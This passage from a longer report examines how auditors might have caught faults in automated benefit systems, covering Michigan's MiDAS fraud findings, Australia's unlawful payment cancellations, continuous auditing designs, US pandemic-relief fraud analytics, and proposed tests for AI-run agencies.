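The results of appeals would have been much more useful. FOX 17 reported from the auditors' figures that judges had affirmed the agency's decision in 8 percent of fraud appeals and 21 percent of other appeals. Suppose 21 percent is what a sound fraud system would have scored, which is a generous standard, and 8 percent is what a faulty one would score. If judges affirmed 8 of the first 100 fraud findings they reviewed, the ratio would be

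(0.08/0.21)⁸ × (0.92/0.79)⁹² ≈ 540.

A reader who started at even odds would then have put the odds that the system was faulty at about 540 to 1. Some caution is necessary because the other 92 percent included cases that judges had dismissed or sent back to the agency, and people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. In all, 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period eventually led to appeals, so a hundred decisions may well have been available during 2014. Gray's clinic was already getting similar results, and he said that almost every case he had seen reach a judge ended in dismissal.

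The growing backlog of appeals delayed those results. Officials could not judge the software's accuracy from the size of the backlog, since a well-founded crackdown would also produce more appeals. Reexamining a random sample of the software's findings would have been quicker. With a true error rate of 85 percent, a sample of 60 would have contained about 51 errors, with a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points either way. Two or three experienced employees could presumably have reviewed the sample in a few weeks.

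The agency could also have counted how often people failed to respond. In the auditors' sample of 60 findings, 46 concerned claimants who had not responded to the original questionnaire. MiDAS treated a failure to respond as fraud. A high rate of nonresponse doesn't prove that people are innocent, but it should make an agency doubt that its letters are arriving.

### What the auditors found, and when

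The auditors' February 2016 report examined the computer system itself, including its security, access controls and exchange of data with the appeals office. The report included the appeal results, but in its response, as FOX 17 printed it, the agency focused on training and security and did not mention the 8 percent.

The April report dealt more directly with the accusations. The auditors counted 60,324 findings of intentional misrepresentation that the agency had issued on 47,350 claims between October 2013 and March 2015. In their sample of 60, they concluded that the agency should have tried harder to reach 22 claimants, whom it had fined a total of $184,795. They also criticized the notices for giving no facts or reasons. Yet they judged that the agency's attempts to contact people had met state and federal requirements, so an audit that checked only those requirements might have passed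 this part of the process.

The findings that Gerdes quotes are about whether the agency had gathered enough evidence and given proper notice. The auditors could have used the same 60 cases to estimate how many people were innocent, but the first such figure for people who had not appealed came from the agency's own review later in 2016. WDET, a Detroit radio station, reported more than the audits had found when it said the auditor general had found almost all of the accused innocent.

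Both reports came out months after the August 2015 change, so their publication cannot have prompted it. The auditors may still have influenced the change while working on them. The April report's project number ends in 14, which suggests they opened the project in 2014, and the agency told them it had begun reviewing its fraud process in 2015. But by August the agency was also facing a federal lawsuit, questions from the Labor Department and months of critical news coverage, and those pressures seem a more likely cause.

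The reports probably did more for people who had already paid. On 25 April 2016, soon after the second report, US Representative Sander Levin of Michigan wrote to the governor about the fraud cases. The agency at first resisted reopening them. In WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases*, its spokesman said that "there's nothing wrong with the system" and that state law barred the agency from reexamining cases more than a year old. Under that rule, the auditors' reports would have come too late for most of the accused. Federal labor officials replied that the limit did not apply because Michigan had been violating federal law when it made the accusations, and the state risked losing $100 million in federal funding. The agency reopened the cases. In January 2017, the official who oversaw the agency credited the auditor general, state lawmakers and Levin with identifying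 its problems, according to the agency's *Michigan UIA to improve customer service* (2017).

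## Australia's automated benefit cancellations, 2022 to 2025

Two Australian agencies broke the law by not updating their software, whereas Michigan's false accusations began with new software. In April 2022 Australia's Parliament changed the rules for cancelling unemployment payments, but the agencies' computer system kept applying the old ones. Over the next 27 months, 964 people lost their payments unlawfully.

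### The Targeted Compliance Framework

Australians who receive unemployment payments usually have to apply for jobs, attend appointments and do other tasks. Since July 2018 the government has enforced these duties, known as mutual obligations, through the Targeted Compliance Framework, a series of escalating penalties that runs on a largely automated computer system. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy and owns the system. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decides on the financial penalties. Outside contractors work with most job seekers and record missed tasks.

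A job seeker who misses a task without a valid reason can receive a demerit. After five demerits in six months, Services Australia checks whether the person can do the tasks. Anyone it judges capable enters the Penalty Zone, where the first missed task costs one week's payment and the second costs two. After the third, the payment stops, and the person has to wait four weeks and apply again. The payment was generally A$715 to A$837 a fortnight in 2025, according to *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies. One estimate put the poverty line for a single adult at A$978.

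### From "must" to "may"

Before 8 April 2022, when someone missed a third task in the Penalty Zone, a Services Australia officer mainly had to decide whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the officer found none, the officer "must" impose the penalty under the law. An amendment that took effect that day changed "must" to "may", so the officer also had to decide whether cancelling the payment was an appropriate response. The government's notes on the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

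The computer system had no step for that second decision. When an officer recorded that a person had no reasonable excuse, the system cancelled the payment at once, as it had since 2018. Officers did not consider the new question on their own either. This was drift without reconfiguration, because nobody decided to ignore the amendment and the agencies did the same thing on 9 April as on 7 April. The change date is therefore the day their conduct became unlawful.

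The amendment was DEWR's own idea. DEWR told the Ombudsman that it had wanted the law to "better reflect existing practice", so it planned no changes to its processes. Its policy staff thought the lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood the new wording. The lawyers also said the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions".

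Services Australia staff nearly caught the problem while the bill was still a draft. On 23 April 2021, 350 days before the amendment took effect, their comments on the draft asked about the removal of "must" and said a meeting with DEWR was "critically important". The agencies met four days later. DEWR then wrote that the bill would support existing processes without changing them, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman saw no evidence that Services Australia raised the matter again.

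### From the amendment to compensation

| Date | Event | Months from the change date |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2022 | Amendment takes effect | 0 |
| 7 July 2023 | Robodebt Royal Commission reports | 15 |
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers warn DEWR | 17 |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft legal advice | 23 |
| 4 July 2024 | DEWR pauses the cancellations | 27 |
| 24 September 2024 | DEWR pauses a second kind of cancellation | 30 |
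| 27 November 2024 | DEWR staff brief the Ombudsman | 32 |
| 4 February 2025 | Ombudsman announces an investigation | 34 |
| 26 February 2025 | DEWR's head informs a Senate committee | 35 |
| 6 August 2025 | Ombudsman's first report | 40 |
| December 2025 | Ombudsman's second report | 44 |
| October 2026 | DEWR starts a new round of compensation | 54 |

Detection took about 17 months, from the amendment to the lawyers' warning. Correction took 818 days if it means stopping the cancellations, and is still incomplete if it means compensating everyone who is owed money.

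The publication date is less clear. On 28 November 2024, 965 days after the change date, DEWR released quarterly statistics with a note that some cancellations "may have been applied incorrectly". DEWR's *Opening Statement* (2025) gave the Senate committee a fuller account 90 days later. By then many of the details had come out through the press and a freedom of information request, according to Power to Persuade's *The TCF is a serious failure of public administration*.

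Robodebt, an earlier Australian scheme, used averaged income data, much as Michigan's software did, to claim that welfare recipients owed the government money. The Robodebt Royal Commission found that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm. DEWR continued to cancel payments automatically for 363 days after the commission reported.

### Ten months of legal advice

The outside lawyers noticed the fault while advising DEWR on a separate issue. DEWR then took almost six weeks to formally request advice on the cancellations. It received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July, almost ten months after the first warning. The final advice arrived in September.

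The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped the cancellations in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk. But the Ombudsman thought the later draft legal advice gave DEWR enough to act on, and that by continuing, DEWR appeared to pass the risk of being wrong to job seekers. The criticism seems fair. If the lawyers had been wrong, a pause would have cost the government a little money, while a person who loses four weeks' income may also lose their home. The cancellations after March 2024 are also harder to call drift, because DEWR let them continue after receiving the draft.

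There were 985 unlawful cancellations in total, more than the number of people affected, because some people lost their payments more than once. Neither agency has published a monthly count, but if the cancellations were spread evenly over the period, about 350 came after the first warning and between 110 and 150 after the draft advice.

Natalie James, then DEWR's secretary (its most senior official), told the Senate committee that the problem "became clear" in July 2024 and that the department stopped the cancellations immediately. Her opening statement did not mention the warning of September 2023 or the draft advice. A senator relying on it would have thought DEWR had acted within days. The full sequence became public with the Ombudsman's report in August 2025.

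James also explained at the hearing why she would not suspend the whole framework. InnovationAus' *Govt's employment tech raises legal doubts* quotes her as saying, "I can't not make decisions that the Act requires me to make." That is a reasonable concern for an official who administers a law, but it is a weaker reason for continuing these particular cancellations, because since 2022 the Act had permitted but not required them.

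The pauses were also incomplete. The amendment had given officers the same discretion over reducing payments as over cancelling them, but DEWR did not pause reductions until 6 March 2025, eight months after it first paused cancellations. In September 2024 it paused a second kind of cancellation, for people who had not got back in touch with employment services within four weeks. Errors in DEWR's internal processes caused 45 more people to lose their payments that way after the pause. In February 2025, Services Australia was still warning job seekers that their next missed task could lead to cancellation.

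### Why routine checks missed it

DEWR tested each software release against its business rules, the written logic that programmers turn into code, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman could not confirm that these tests compared the system with the law. Services Australia had a tool for finding decisions that the law did not support, but it would probably have missed the automatic cancellations because the agency assumed they were lawful. DEWR's audit committee received notice of new legislation twice a year, but this did not expose the problem either.

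Neither the Ombudsman nor DEWR credits a budget document or a national audit with finding the fault. Spending figures would have been of little use because the cancellations were small and continued as before, whereas Michigan's penalty account grew. At about A$1,450 each, the 985 cancellations come to A$1.4 million over 27 months. Paying 640,000 people A$715 a fortnight would cost about A$12 billion a year, so the cancellations amount to roughly 0.005 percent of spending over that period. A log of software changes would not have helped either, because there was no change to record.

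A simple count might have worked. Under the amended law, some people without a reasonable excuse should have kept their payments because an officer judged cancellation inappropriate. Under the software, none could. If a lawful process spares a share *s* of people, and each case is independent, the chance that it spares nobody among the first *n* is

(1 − *s*)ⁿ.

DEWR's 2025 review set out to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if officers had used the discretion lawfully. It recommended immediate compensation for 651 of the 964 cases, about two thirds. If a lawful process would have spared two thirds of people, the chance of ten cancellations in a row was about 1 in 59,000. At the average pace, the first ten took just over eight days. The 2025 reviewers may have been more generous than officers in 2022 would have been. But even if a lawful process had spared only 5 percent,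 the chance of 60 cancellations in a row would have been less than 5 percent, and at the same pace the first 60 took about 50 days.

The statistics would have helped only someone who already knew that "may" required a new decision. That person could instead have asked an officer where on the screen to enter that decision.

### Deloitte's review of the system

In December 2024 the government hired the consulting firm Deloitte to examine the computer system. Deloitte finished its *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) in June, and DEWR released it on 14 August. Deloitte found that programmers had often written fixes directly into the code, bypassing the part of the system designed to hold the rules. This left thousands of lines of duplicate and conflicting code. No complete map linked the code to the law, so any change risked unexpected effects elsewhere.

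Deloitte blamed the condition of the code partly on the lack of a dedicated maintenance budget. A careful reader of DEWR's budget might have noticed this, but it would not have revealed the cancellations. Deloitte also found no evidence that the system had ever included a way to exercise discretion, or that anyone had switched one off.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman summarized Deloitte's review as finding the system "increasingly unstable". The instability arose when people modified the code. Deloitte also considered the system stable in the sense that it reliably carried out its programmed logic, but that logic did not match the law.

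DEWR had also identified three earlier incidents, separate from the 964 cases, that led to wrong penalties for 1,326 people. Deloitte attributed two of them to design errors made in 2018, so the software was working as designed. DEWR staff accidentally caused the other while fixing the first. Staff had spotted part of that first incident in April 2020 but misjudged it while mutual obligations were on hold for COVID-19, and DEWR did not release the fix until August 2023.

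Deloitte concluded that it could not provide assurance about the system's decisions, but it did not think the known errors justified suspending the whole framework. It compared the 1,326 people with a caseload of more than 640,000 a month over five years, and put the detected error rate below 0.01 percent, against 5 to 6.5 percent for manual data processing. This comparison makes the system look more accurate than it was, because most of those monthly cases involved no financial penalty and the 1,326 did not include the 964. Every cancellation for persistent failures after April 2022 skipped a step the law required.

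Deloitte also could not check live data, and DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025) notes that the review did not cover Services Australia's systems or human decision-making. Deloitte later confirmed that some of its footnotes and references were wrong, and DEWR replaced the documents in September 2025.

### The safeguards and the agencies' answers

Deloitte's most urgent recommendation was to block the system from sending cancellations to Services Australia while cancellations were paused. It also recommended that DEWR make only essential changes to the system, have policy, legal and technical staff assess each one, and keep copies of the current version so that it could go back if a change went wrong. Restoring an old version would have fixed the misread leases in the earlier example, but every version of this system since 2018 had the same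 fault.

The Ombudsman's seven recommendations dealt more directly with changes in the law. The Ombudsman recommended a short guide for everyone drafting legislation on who must check that automated systems will still comply. The other recommendations included continuing checks of the system against the law, yearly training on discretion, and a plan for correcting errors that affect many people at once. DEWR accepted all seven recommendations, and Services Australia accepted the five that applied to it. DEWR acknowledged that its oversight of the framework was "fragmented across legal, policy and operations".

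The 2022 law required DEWR's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of rules on fairness, privacy and transparency in digital employment services, but the framework was already overdue. DEWR had drafted it but delayed issuing it after the Robodebt report to wait for a government-wide approach to automated decisions. The Ombudsman thought DEWR could have issued the rules and revised them later. DEWR reported that the rules were still a draft in late October 2026, after a public consultation in September.

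### How many people

The figure of 964 covers only people whose benefits were cancelled for persistent failures between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that 46 percent of them were First Nations Australians, who made up 16 percent of people using the employment program in roughly the same period. About a quarter of the 964 had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness.

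Estimates that include other kinds of penalty are much higher. After DEWR paused more penalties in March 2025, the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS) said at least 10,000 people might have faced unlawful or invalid ones. Economic Justice Australia, a legal advocacy group, later estimated that about 310,000 people had lost their payments illegally. The Antipoverty Centre repeated that estimate last October in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026).

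The largest estimate depends mainly on the cancellations for not getting back in touch. DEWR's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program* argued that many of those people may have lost nothing, since a large majority reported having a job three months later. But someone who had a job by then could still have gone without food before finding it. Later employment is relevant to how much compensation people should get, but it does not settle whether the cancellations were lawful.

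### Compensation and a partial restart

DEWR began contacting the 964 people on 5 June 2025, eleven months after the pause. By 1 December, 604 of them had received a total of A$872,964, an average of about A$1,445 each, or roughly four weeks' payment. Anyone who had borrowed money or paid late fees had to file a separate claim.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman judged this approach neither fair nor reasonable. Job seekers had to find records up to three years old to prove the effects of the agencies' mistake. DEWR's first letter did not give the date of the unlawful cancellation, and its final letter left out the amount they would receive. The Ombudsman wanted DEWR to ask about all of the job seekers' losses, including stress, before deciding what to pay.

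In December 2025, 17 months after the pause, the government's mid-year budget update included A$44 million for the framework, The Point (2026) reported. Most of it would pay for human decision-makers, with some for fixing the system and for compensation. In October 2026, DEWR began inviting people in batches to claim under a wider scheme that also covers non-financial losses. People without an invitation can also apply.

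On 26 October 2026 DEWR resumed cancelling payments for people who do not get back in touch within four weeks. Simon Duggan, James's successor as secretary, had said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that these cancellations would resume only if the system passed testing and officers had better guidance. The Antipoverty Centre, ACOSS and three other groups that advise DEWR on the framework objected that DEWR had not shown how its new processes would prevent unlawful decisions. Cancellations for persistent failures remain paused. DEWR expects to resume them in early 2027, with an officer considering each person's circumstances first.

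## Continuous auditing, from AT&T's billing to US pandemic relief

In Australia, a running count of cancellations might have exposed the fault within about two months, but nobody kept one. Software can update such a count daily. Auditors have been trying to build tools like this since the 1980s. In this approach, known as continuous auditing, the auditor's software tests transactions or controls as they occur or soon after. A control is any check meant to prevent or catch errors, such as a rule that a second employee must approve large payments.

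### Two early designs

One early idea was to put the auditor's test inside the software under audit. *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (Groomer and Murthy, 2018; first published in 1989) described embedded audit modules, code that programmers build into an application to capture information an auditor would want. The auditor reads the results through a separate interface. The modules can support compliance tests, which check whether staff followed a control, and substantive tests, which check whether the recorded amounts are right. In a benefits agency, a module could copy every refusal that went out without a supervisor's approval.

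Researchers at AT&T, the US telephone company, used a less intrusive method. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 2018; first published in 1991) describes the Continuous Process Auditing System, which they developed at the company's Bell Laboratories for its internal auditors. *CPAS/CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) traces the project to a survey by internal auditors, who had identified the company's large computer systems as a potentially very large risk.

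### How the AT&T system worked

The system first collected data from reports that AT&T's mainframe computers already produced regularly for managers. The team added an instruction to send the auditors a copy of each report they needed. According to Vasarhelyi, this was the only change to the audited software. A second computer picked up the copies every few minutes and mailed them to the auditors' workstation, where a program extracted the useful numbers and stored them in a database.

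Metrics were numbers taken directly from the reports. For billing, they included how many bills were due to go out, how many the company had held back because of serious errors, and the total amount billed. The workstation compared each metric with a standard, such as the number of bills expected for that day of the week, and showed an alarm if the metric fell outside it.

Other tests, called analytics, compared metrics with one another. For example, the amount billed should equal the value of the invoices received, minus those that failed an error check, plus or minus any change in the value of invoices held over. If the two amounts didn't match, some invoices might have gone missing.

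The same idea works along a whole chain of steps. In an example of long-distance billing, Vasarhelyi supposed that other phone companies send in records of calls on magnetic tapes. On average, 2.3 tapes make up one dataset, a dataset holds 130,000 calls, a call costs 71 cents, and 47 percent of customers get a 25 percent discount. If the discounted customers make a proportionate share of the calls, each tape should lead to billing of about

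(130,000 / 2.3) × $0.71 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.47) ≈ $35,400.

If 100 tapes arrive and the company bills $2.5 million instead of the expected $3.5 million, the auditor can check each step to find where the calls went missing.

These ratios vary from day to day, which limits the faults the test can detect. Vasarhelyi gave a range of 1.8 to 2.8 tapes per dataset for a fairly stable process. Over that range, the expected billing runs from about $29,100 to $45,300 per tape, so a fault that lost a tenth of the calls could go unnoticed. Auditors can narrow the range by setting separate standards for different suppliers. In the example, small independent phone companies average 0.7 tapes per dataset and the large regional ones average 2.7.

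The team found that it needed four levels of alarm. The lowest reported problems in the auditing system, and the next alerted the managers who ran the billing. The third called in the auditor for an "exception audit", and the highest warned top management of a crisis. To follow up, the auditor opened an on-screen flowchart of the billing system and moved down to the part with the problem. The auditor could also read the original reports behind the numbers. Vasarhelyi expected auditors to run their yearly tests daily and step in only when something looked wrong.

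The continuous auditing system took more work to set up than a traditional audit. The auditors had to understand the billing system in detail, and much of that knowledge was scattered across manuals, software and the people who used it. Most organizations also lacked the data to set sensible alarm levels. Vasarhelyi acknowledged that the team had done very little to validate the rules it built into the system. The team tested the prototype on two financial systems, one of which was changing rapidly, so they started with basic tests and added more as auditors used them.

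Vasarhelyi also saw why automated systems need this kind of monitoring. When software replaces a clerk, the clerk's supervisor often disappears too. The process then loses the "sniff test", a person's ability to notice something very unusual without knowing in advance what to look for. Michigan's software produced tens of thousands of fraud findings without that check. Vasarhelyi also recognized that even a well-tested system that nobody has changed in years can go wrong if the computer systems that feed it data change. A new law can have the same effect, as it did in Australia.

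### Auditing or monitoring

AT&T tested the system over four years but never put it into full use, partly because other departments resisted it, according to the business magazine CFO. Vasarhelyi told the magazine that critics inside the company had said, "This is not auditing, it's monitoring". He thought the distinction was misplaced because "auditing is supervision".

The profession still distinguishes continuous monitoring from continuous auditing, based on who does the testing. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Continuous Auditing* (2015), a guide for company and government auditors, assigns monitoring to management and auditing to auditors. A daily search for duplicate payments at a benefits agency is monitoring if the head of payments runs it and auditing if the IG does. The IG can also test whether the manager's search works, which may be a better use of a small staff.

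The distinction matters because auditors should not judge their own work. Suppose the IG's office runs the daily search and the agency comes to rely on it. If the search misses a large fraud, the IG will have to investigate a failure that is partly the office's own. The Institute of Internal Auditors therefore allows auditors to develop a test and hand it to management, but warns them not to take ownership of the monitoring.

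### Whose computer runs the test

Independence is also a technical problem, because an embedded module runs on the audited agency's own computers. The agency's programmers have to install it and keep it working through every update, and they could switch it off by accident or on purpose. They would also know what it looks for, which would help anyone trying to avoid it.

John Fogarty, then at the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche, told CFO magazine that clients worried about the security of running an outside auditor's code on their systems and about how it would interact with other software. Internal auditors had therefore taken the first steps toward continuous auditing, although they work for the organization they audit.

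Copying reports, as AT&T did, lets auditors run the test on their own computer, but they see only what the reports contain. A third design came from a pilot at the US internal audit department of Siemens, the German engineering company. *Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (2018) describes a separate system that could read data from the company's software but could not change it.

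| Design | Where the test runs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded module | Inside the audited software | The audited body's programmers can alter or disable it |
| Copied reports (AT&T) | On the auditor's computer | The auditor sees only what the reports include |
| Read-only connection (Siemens) | On a separate system | The audited body can cut off access |

For a government agency, the read-only connection seems the best of the three, particularly if the software also alerts the auditor whenever the connection fails. It still depends on honest data, and a consultant quoted by CFO pointed out that a chief executive who wants to cheat can have a transaction removed from the system. Drift should be easier to catch than deliberate fraud because it is unintended, so nobody has a reason to hide it, at least until managers discover it and worry about being blamed.

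### Why pandemic relief was "pay and chase"

The largest US attempt at this kind of oversight came out of the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020 Congress created the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a group of about 20 IGs, to oversee relief spending that eventually exceeded $5 trillion across more than 500 programs. Much of the early money went out under an approach investigators call "pay and chase," in which the agency pays first and investigators later try to recover whatever went to the wrong people.

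The Paycheck Protection Program, which made loans to small businesses, issued about 1.7 million loans worth $343 billion in its first 14 days, in April 2020, an average of roughly $200,000 each. Michael Horowitz, then chair of the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, told a House subcommittee that these loans had "few, if any, controls" to check whether applicants were legitimate (*Statement of Michael E. Horowitz*, 2024). The committee's executive director, Kenneth Dieffenbach, later told senators that agencies had often put speed of payment ahead of reasonable checks. One lesson he listed was that agencies should not simply take applicants' word about who they are and whether they qualify (*Statement of Kenneth R. Dieffenbach*, 2026).

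The agencies had a good reason to hurry, since a business that couldn't pay its staff in April might have closed by June. But according to Horowitz, agencies such as the Small Business Administration sometimes did not use Do Not Pay, an existing Treasury service that lets agencies compare applicants with lists of people and companies that should not receive money.

The government had also let a better tool, the Recovery Operations Center, lapse in 2015. Congress had funded the center, a data analysis office run by IGs, in 2009 to oversee an $800 billion economic stimulus. GAO had urged Congress to preserve it, but it closed and parts of it went to the Treasury. When the pandemic began, the new committee had no analytics of its own. Congress gave it $40 million in early 2021 to build a center. Agencies had distributed more than $1 trillion between the start of the pandemic and the new center's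 creation.

Horowitz argued that advanced analytics could have prevented hundreds of millions of dollars in fraud during that gap, and possibly billions. He was asking Congress to keep his own center open at the time. Agencies that ignored Do Not Pay might have ignored the old center too, but the lapse meant they could not use it even if they wanted to.

The new center nearly met the same fate, because the committee was due to close on 30 September 2025. In July 2025, Congress extended the committee to 30 September 2034, gave it $88 million, and added the programs funded by that summer's tax and spending law to its responsibilities. The committee has since asked Congress to make its money available automatically, without waiting for OMB to apportion it, so that a funding dispute cannot interrupt its work.

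### What the committee matches

Do Not Pay works mainly from lists of names already known to be a problem, while the committee's center looks for connections that aren't on any list. By March 2026 the center held more than a billion records from 70 sources, including relief applications, law enforcement data and commercial databases.

The center first has to work out which records belong to the same person, a task called entity resolution. One application may be from "Robert J. Smith" and another from "Bob Smith", with the day and month of birth reversed. Software then links each applicant to bank accounts, phone numbers, addresses and the IP addresses they used. According to Dieffenbach, who also testified to a House subcommittee in January 2026, the resulting map has 622 million points and 1.65 billion links between them. The map can show, for example, that 40 supposedly unrelated businesses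 had their loans paid into one bank account, even if each application looks normal.

The links can widen an investigation, as in the case of Blueacorn, a company that helped businesses apply for the loans. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) credits the committee's analysts with expanding the investigation from 210 potential subjects to 1,596 and raising the estimated loss from $13.6 million to $111.5 million. The company's two founders each received a ten-year sentence.

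Auditors need legal access to data as much as they need software. Since 2016, IGs have been exempt from a law that restricts how agencies match their records. Even so, by September 2024 the committee was managing more than 120 agreements covering 59 sources. An auditor who wants daily data from an agency may have to negotiate for a long time before testing anything.

The committee also built a model to help investigators choose which complaints to pursue. Before the pandemic, the hotline of the Small Business Administration's IG received fewer than 1,000 complaints a year. In the early months of the pandemic, it received 6,000 a week.

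### Three alerts about past payments

In January 2023 the committee published an alert about two loan programs at the Small Business Administration. Its analysts had picked out 2.7 million applications with possible irregularities. They sent the Social Security Administration the name, date of birth and Social Security number from each one, and asked whether the number was real, whether the name and birth date matched it, and whether the person was alive. The answers took less than two weeks and showed that people had used 69,000 questionable numbers to obtain $5.4 billion.

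In May 2025, the analysts looked at people who had received both a business loan and low-income housing benefits. They found more than 40,000 cases in which the applicant had reported a much higher income to the loan program than to the housing department. The loans in those cases totaled over $860 million. Some applicants may have lied to one program or the other, and others may have had their identities stolen.

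The largest estimate came in June 2025. The analysts asked the same three questions about a random sample from 67.5 million applications that had received money through the two loan programs or pandemic unemployment benefits. From this sample, they estimated that the programs had made about $79 billion in potentially fraudulent payments linked to more than 1.4 million suspect Social Security numbers.

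The estimate rose from $5.4 billion to $79 billion because the second check covered more programs and did not start from applications that already looked odd. The increase doesn't mean that fraud grew. Both figures also describe only potential fraud, since a genuine applicant could fail the check because of a typing error or a change of name after marriage. Someone the Social Security Administration reported as dead in 2025 might also have been alive when they applied in 2020. The committee later obtained dates of death from Do Not Pay to separate people who died before applying from those who died afterward, and in its spring 2026 report it was still estimating how much money was involved.

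The Social Security Administration took only days to answer, but the committee did not publish the result of the check until 62 months after the first business loans.

### An engine for 20,000 applications a second

The committee proposes running such checks before an agency pays. It has built a "Fraud Prevention Engine" that can review about 20,000 applications a second, according to Dieffenbach. At that speed, it could review all 67.5 million pandemic applications in under an hour.

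The engine combines three methods. Fixed rules flag obvious problems, such as a nonexistent Social Security number. One set of machine learning models detects applications that resemble known frauds, and another detects unusual applications. The committee trained the models on about five million applications for pandemic disaster loans. The engine gives each application a risk score, and the committee would then tell the agency and its IG whether it had found no issues, some irregularities or signs of a fraud scheme. Applications with signs of a scheme would get further analysis and possibly an investigation.

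Dieffenbach called the engine a proof of concept in his January and February testimony and said the committee looked forward to deploying it. The spring report called it a pilot that "will be used" for a second round of screening before payment. Its speed therefore measures what the software can process, and neither the testimony nor the report gives an error rate.

Even a low error rate would flag many honest applicants. The suspect numbers in the June 2025 estimate amount to about 2 percent of the applications. Suppose the engine catches 90 percent of bad applications and wrongly flags only 2 percent of honest ones. Out of a million applications, it would flag 18,000 of the 20,000 bad ones and 19,600 of the 980,000 honest ones. Slightly more than half of the people flagged would have done nothing wrong, and each would need a person to review their case, because refusing them automatically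 would repeat Michigan's mistake.

In *Harnessing Real-Time Analytics for Public Accountability*, an article for national audit offices, Kalaintzis warns that too many false alarms exhaust staff and recommends that every alert show the evidence behind it. That evidence would also help a wrongly flagged applicant if the agency passed it on.

Screening before payment brings back the independence problem. Dieffenbach told the Senate committee that agencies and the Treasury remain the first line of defense and that the IGs' role is complementary. Officially, the engine only advises, but an agency in a hurry may come to treat a good score as permission to pay. If a fraud got through, the IGs would have to examine a decision that their own tool had influenced.

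### Estimates, recoveries and losses prevented

The committee's most impressive numbers do not all measure the same thing.

| Amount | What it measures | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $79 billion | Past payments linked to suspect Social Security numbers | Estimate of potential fraud |
| Potentially tens of billions | Payments the engine would have flagged from March 2020 | Estimate of what might have happened |
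| $2.5 billion | Potential losses in more than 1,200 investigations the committee supported | Under investigation or in court, partly settled |
| More than $500 million | Money the committee has helped recover | Recovered |
| None reported | Payments the engine has stopped | Pilot |

Horowitz thought that early checks would likely have saved hundreds of millions of dollars, "if not over a billion", of the $5.4 billion flagged in the first alert. That is perhaps a fifth of the total. He did not explain why the savings would be so much smaller than the amount flagged, but presumably some of the flagged applicants were genuine, and some of the others would have tried again with a better false identity.

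The recoveries are large for an office that spends about $18.5 million a year. They equal about 0.6 percent of the $79 billion, although some of the recovered money came from other programs. The committee also built a model to help the IG at the government's pension insurer choose which applications to review in a $91 billion aid program for pension plans. That work led to $262 million in recoveries.

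An agency could measure prevention better by running the engine on all applications, acting on its warnings for only a randomly chosen half, and investigating the flagged applications in both halves. The difference in confirmed fraud paid would show how much the warnings had saved. The agency would have to let some suspicious payments through, which might be hard to defend in public, so it could limit the trial to small payments. The committee has promised to track and share the engine's results, and this comparison would make them much more convincing.

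### Federal prisons and Lithuania

Other oversight offices have found simpler ways to report sooner. The 2025 tax and spending law gave the Federal Bureau of Prisons $5 billion for pay, benefits and buildings. The Justice Department's inspector general put a chart on its public website that tracks how the bureau plans to use the money and how it spends it, instead of waiting to audit the finished spending. The office's *Oversight of the $5 Billion Provided to the Federal Bureau of Prisons* promises updates and further reports. Readers can see early whether the money for repairs is going unspent. The chart is less useful for judging the quality of a repair, which requires a visit like those Peru's auditors make to public works during construction.

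Lithuania's National Audit Office sped up part of the financial audit in March 2026 by introducing Finauto. The software converts public bodies' financial statements from PDF files into data, compares them with the finance ministry's records, and flags entries such as double payments, negative expenses and adjustments made after the books closed. According to the office's *Robotic auditing already in Lithuania* (2026), Finauto takes 15 minutes to do work that took an auditor four to eight hours for each institution. The office expects to save at least 2,000 hours a year, which implies roughly 260 to 530 such reviews.

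The audited body can also correct its accounts before the auditors give their opinion, and so before publication. But Finauto starts from financial statements, which a public body prepares after the period they cover. Kalaintzis wrote that direct feeds of government data could cut the audit cycle "from months to minutes". Lithuania has made that cut for one task, but its auditors still have to wait for the statements.

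### Testing the agency's own decisions

All of these tools test payments or the people who receive them. None would have caught the misread leases in the earlier example, because the refused applicants were genuine, their Social Security numbers were valid, and the agency paid them nothing. To find that fault, an auditor would have to test how the agency decides applications.

Auditors can adapt the AT&T design to AI-run agencies by checking decisions instead of bills. They would need five kinds of record, each with its own standard and alarm.

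| Record | Test | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Does the running version match one that an official approved? | A supplier's unapproved update |
| Instructions and rules | Has the text changed since the last approval? | An edit that asks applicants for an extra document |
| Old cases, run again | Does the system still decide them the same way? | The misread leases |
| New cases written from the law | Does the system reach the answer the law requires? | Australia's missing discretion |
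| Reversal rate | How often does a person who reexamines a decision overturn it? | Michigan's false accusations |

The first two tests take little work. Software can compute a short code, called a hash, from a file, and changing even one character in the file almost certainly produces a different code. If the agency's system sent the auditor the codes for its model and instructions every hour, the auditor would know of any change within an hour, without reading the files. Where a supplier runs the model on its own computers, the agency may have to rely on the supplier to tell it which version it is using. The contract would need to require notice of every change, and the auditor could use the other tests to check on the supplier.

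A log of changes shows that something is different, but not whether it matters. For that, the auditor can replay old cases. Suppose the benefits agency decides 5,000 claims a day, and the lease that the new model misreads appears in the 100 valid claims it wrongly refuses, or 2 percent of the total. If the auditor runs *n* randomly chosen old claims through the new version, the chance of including at least one with that lease is

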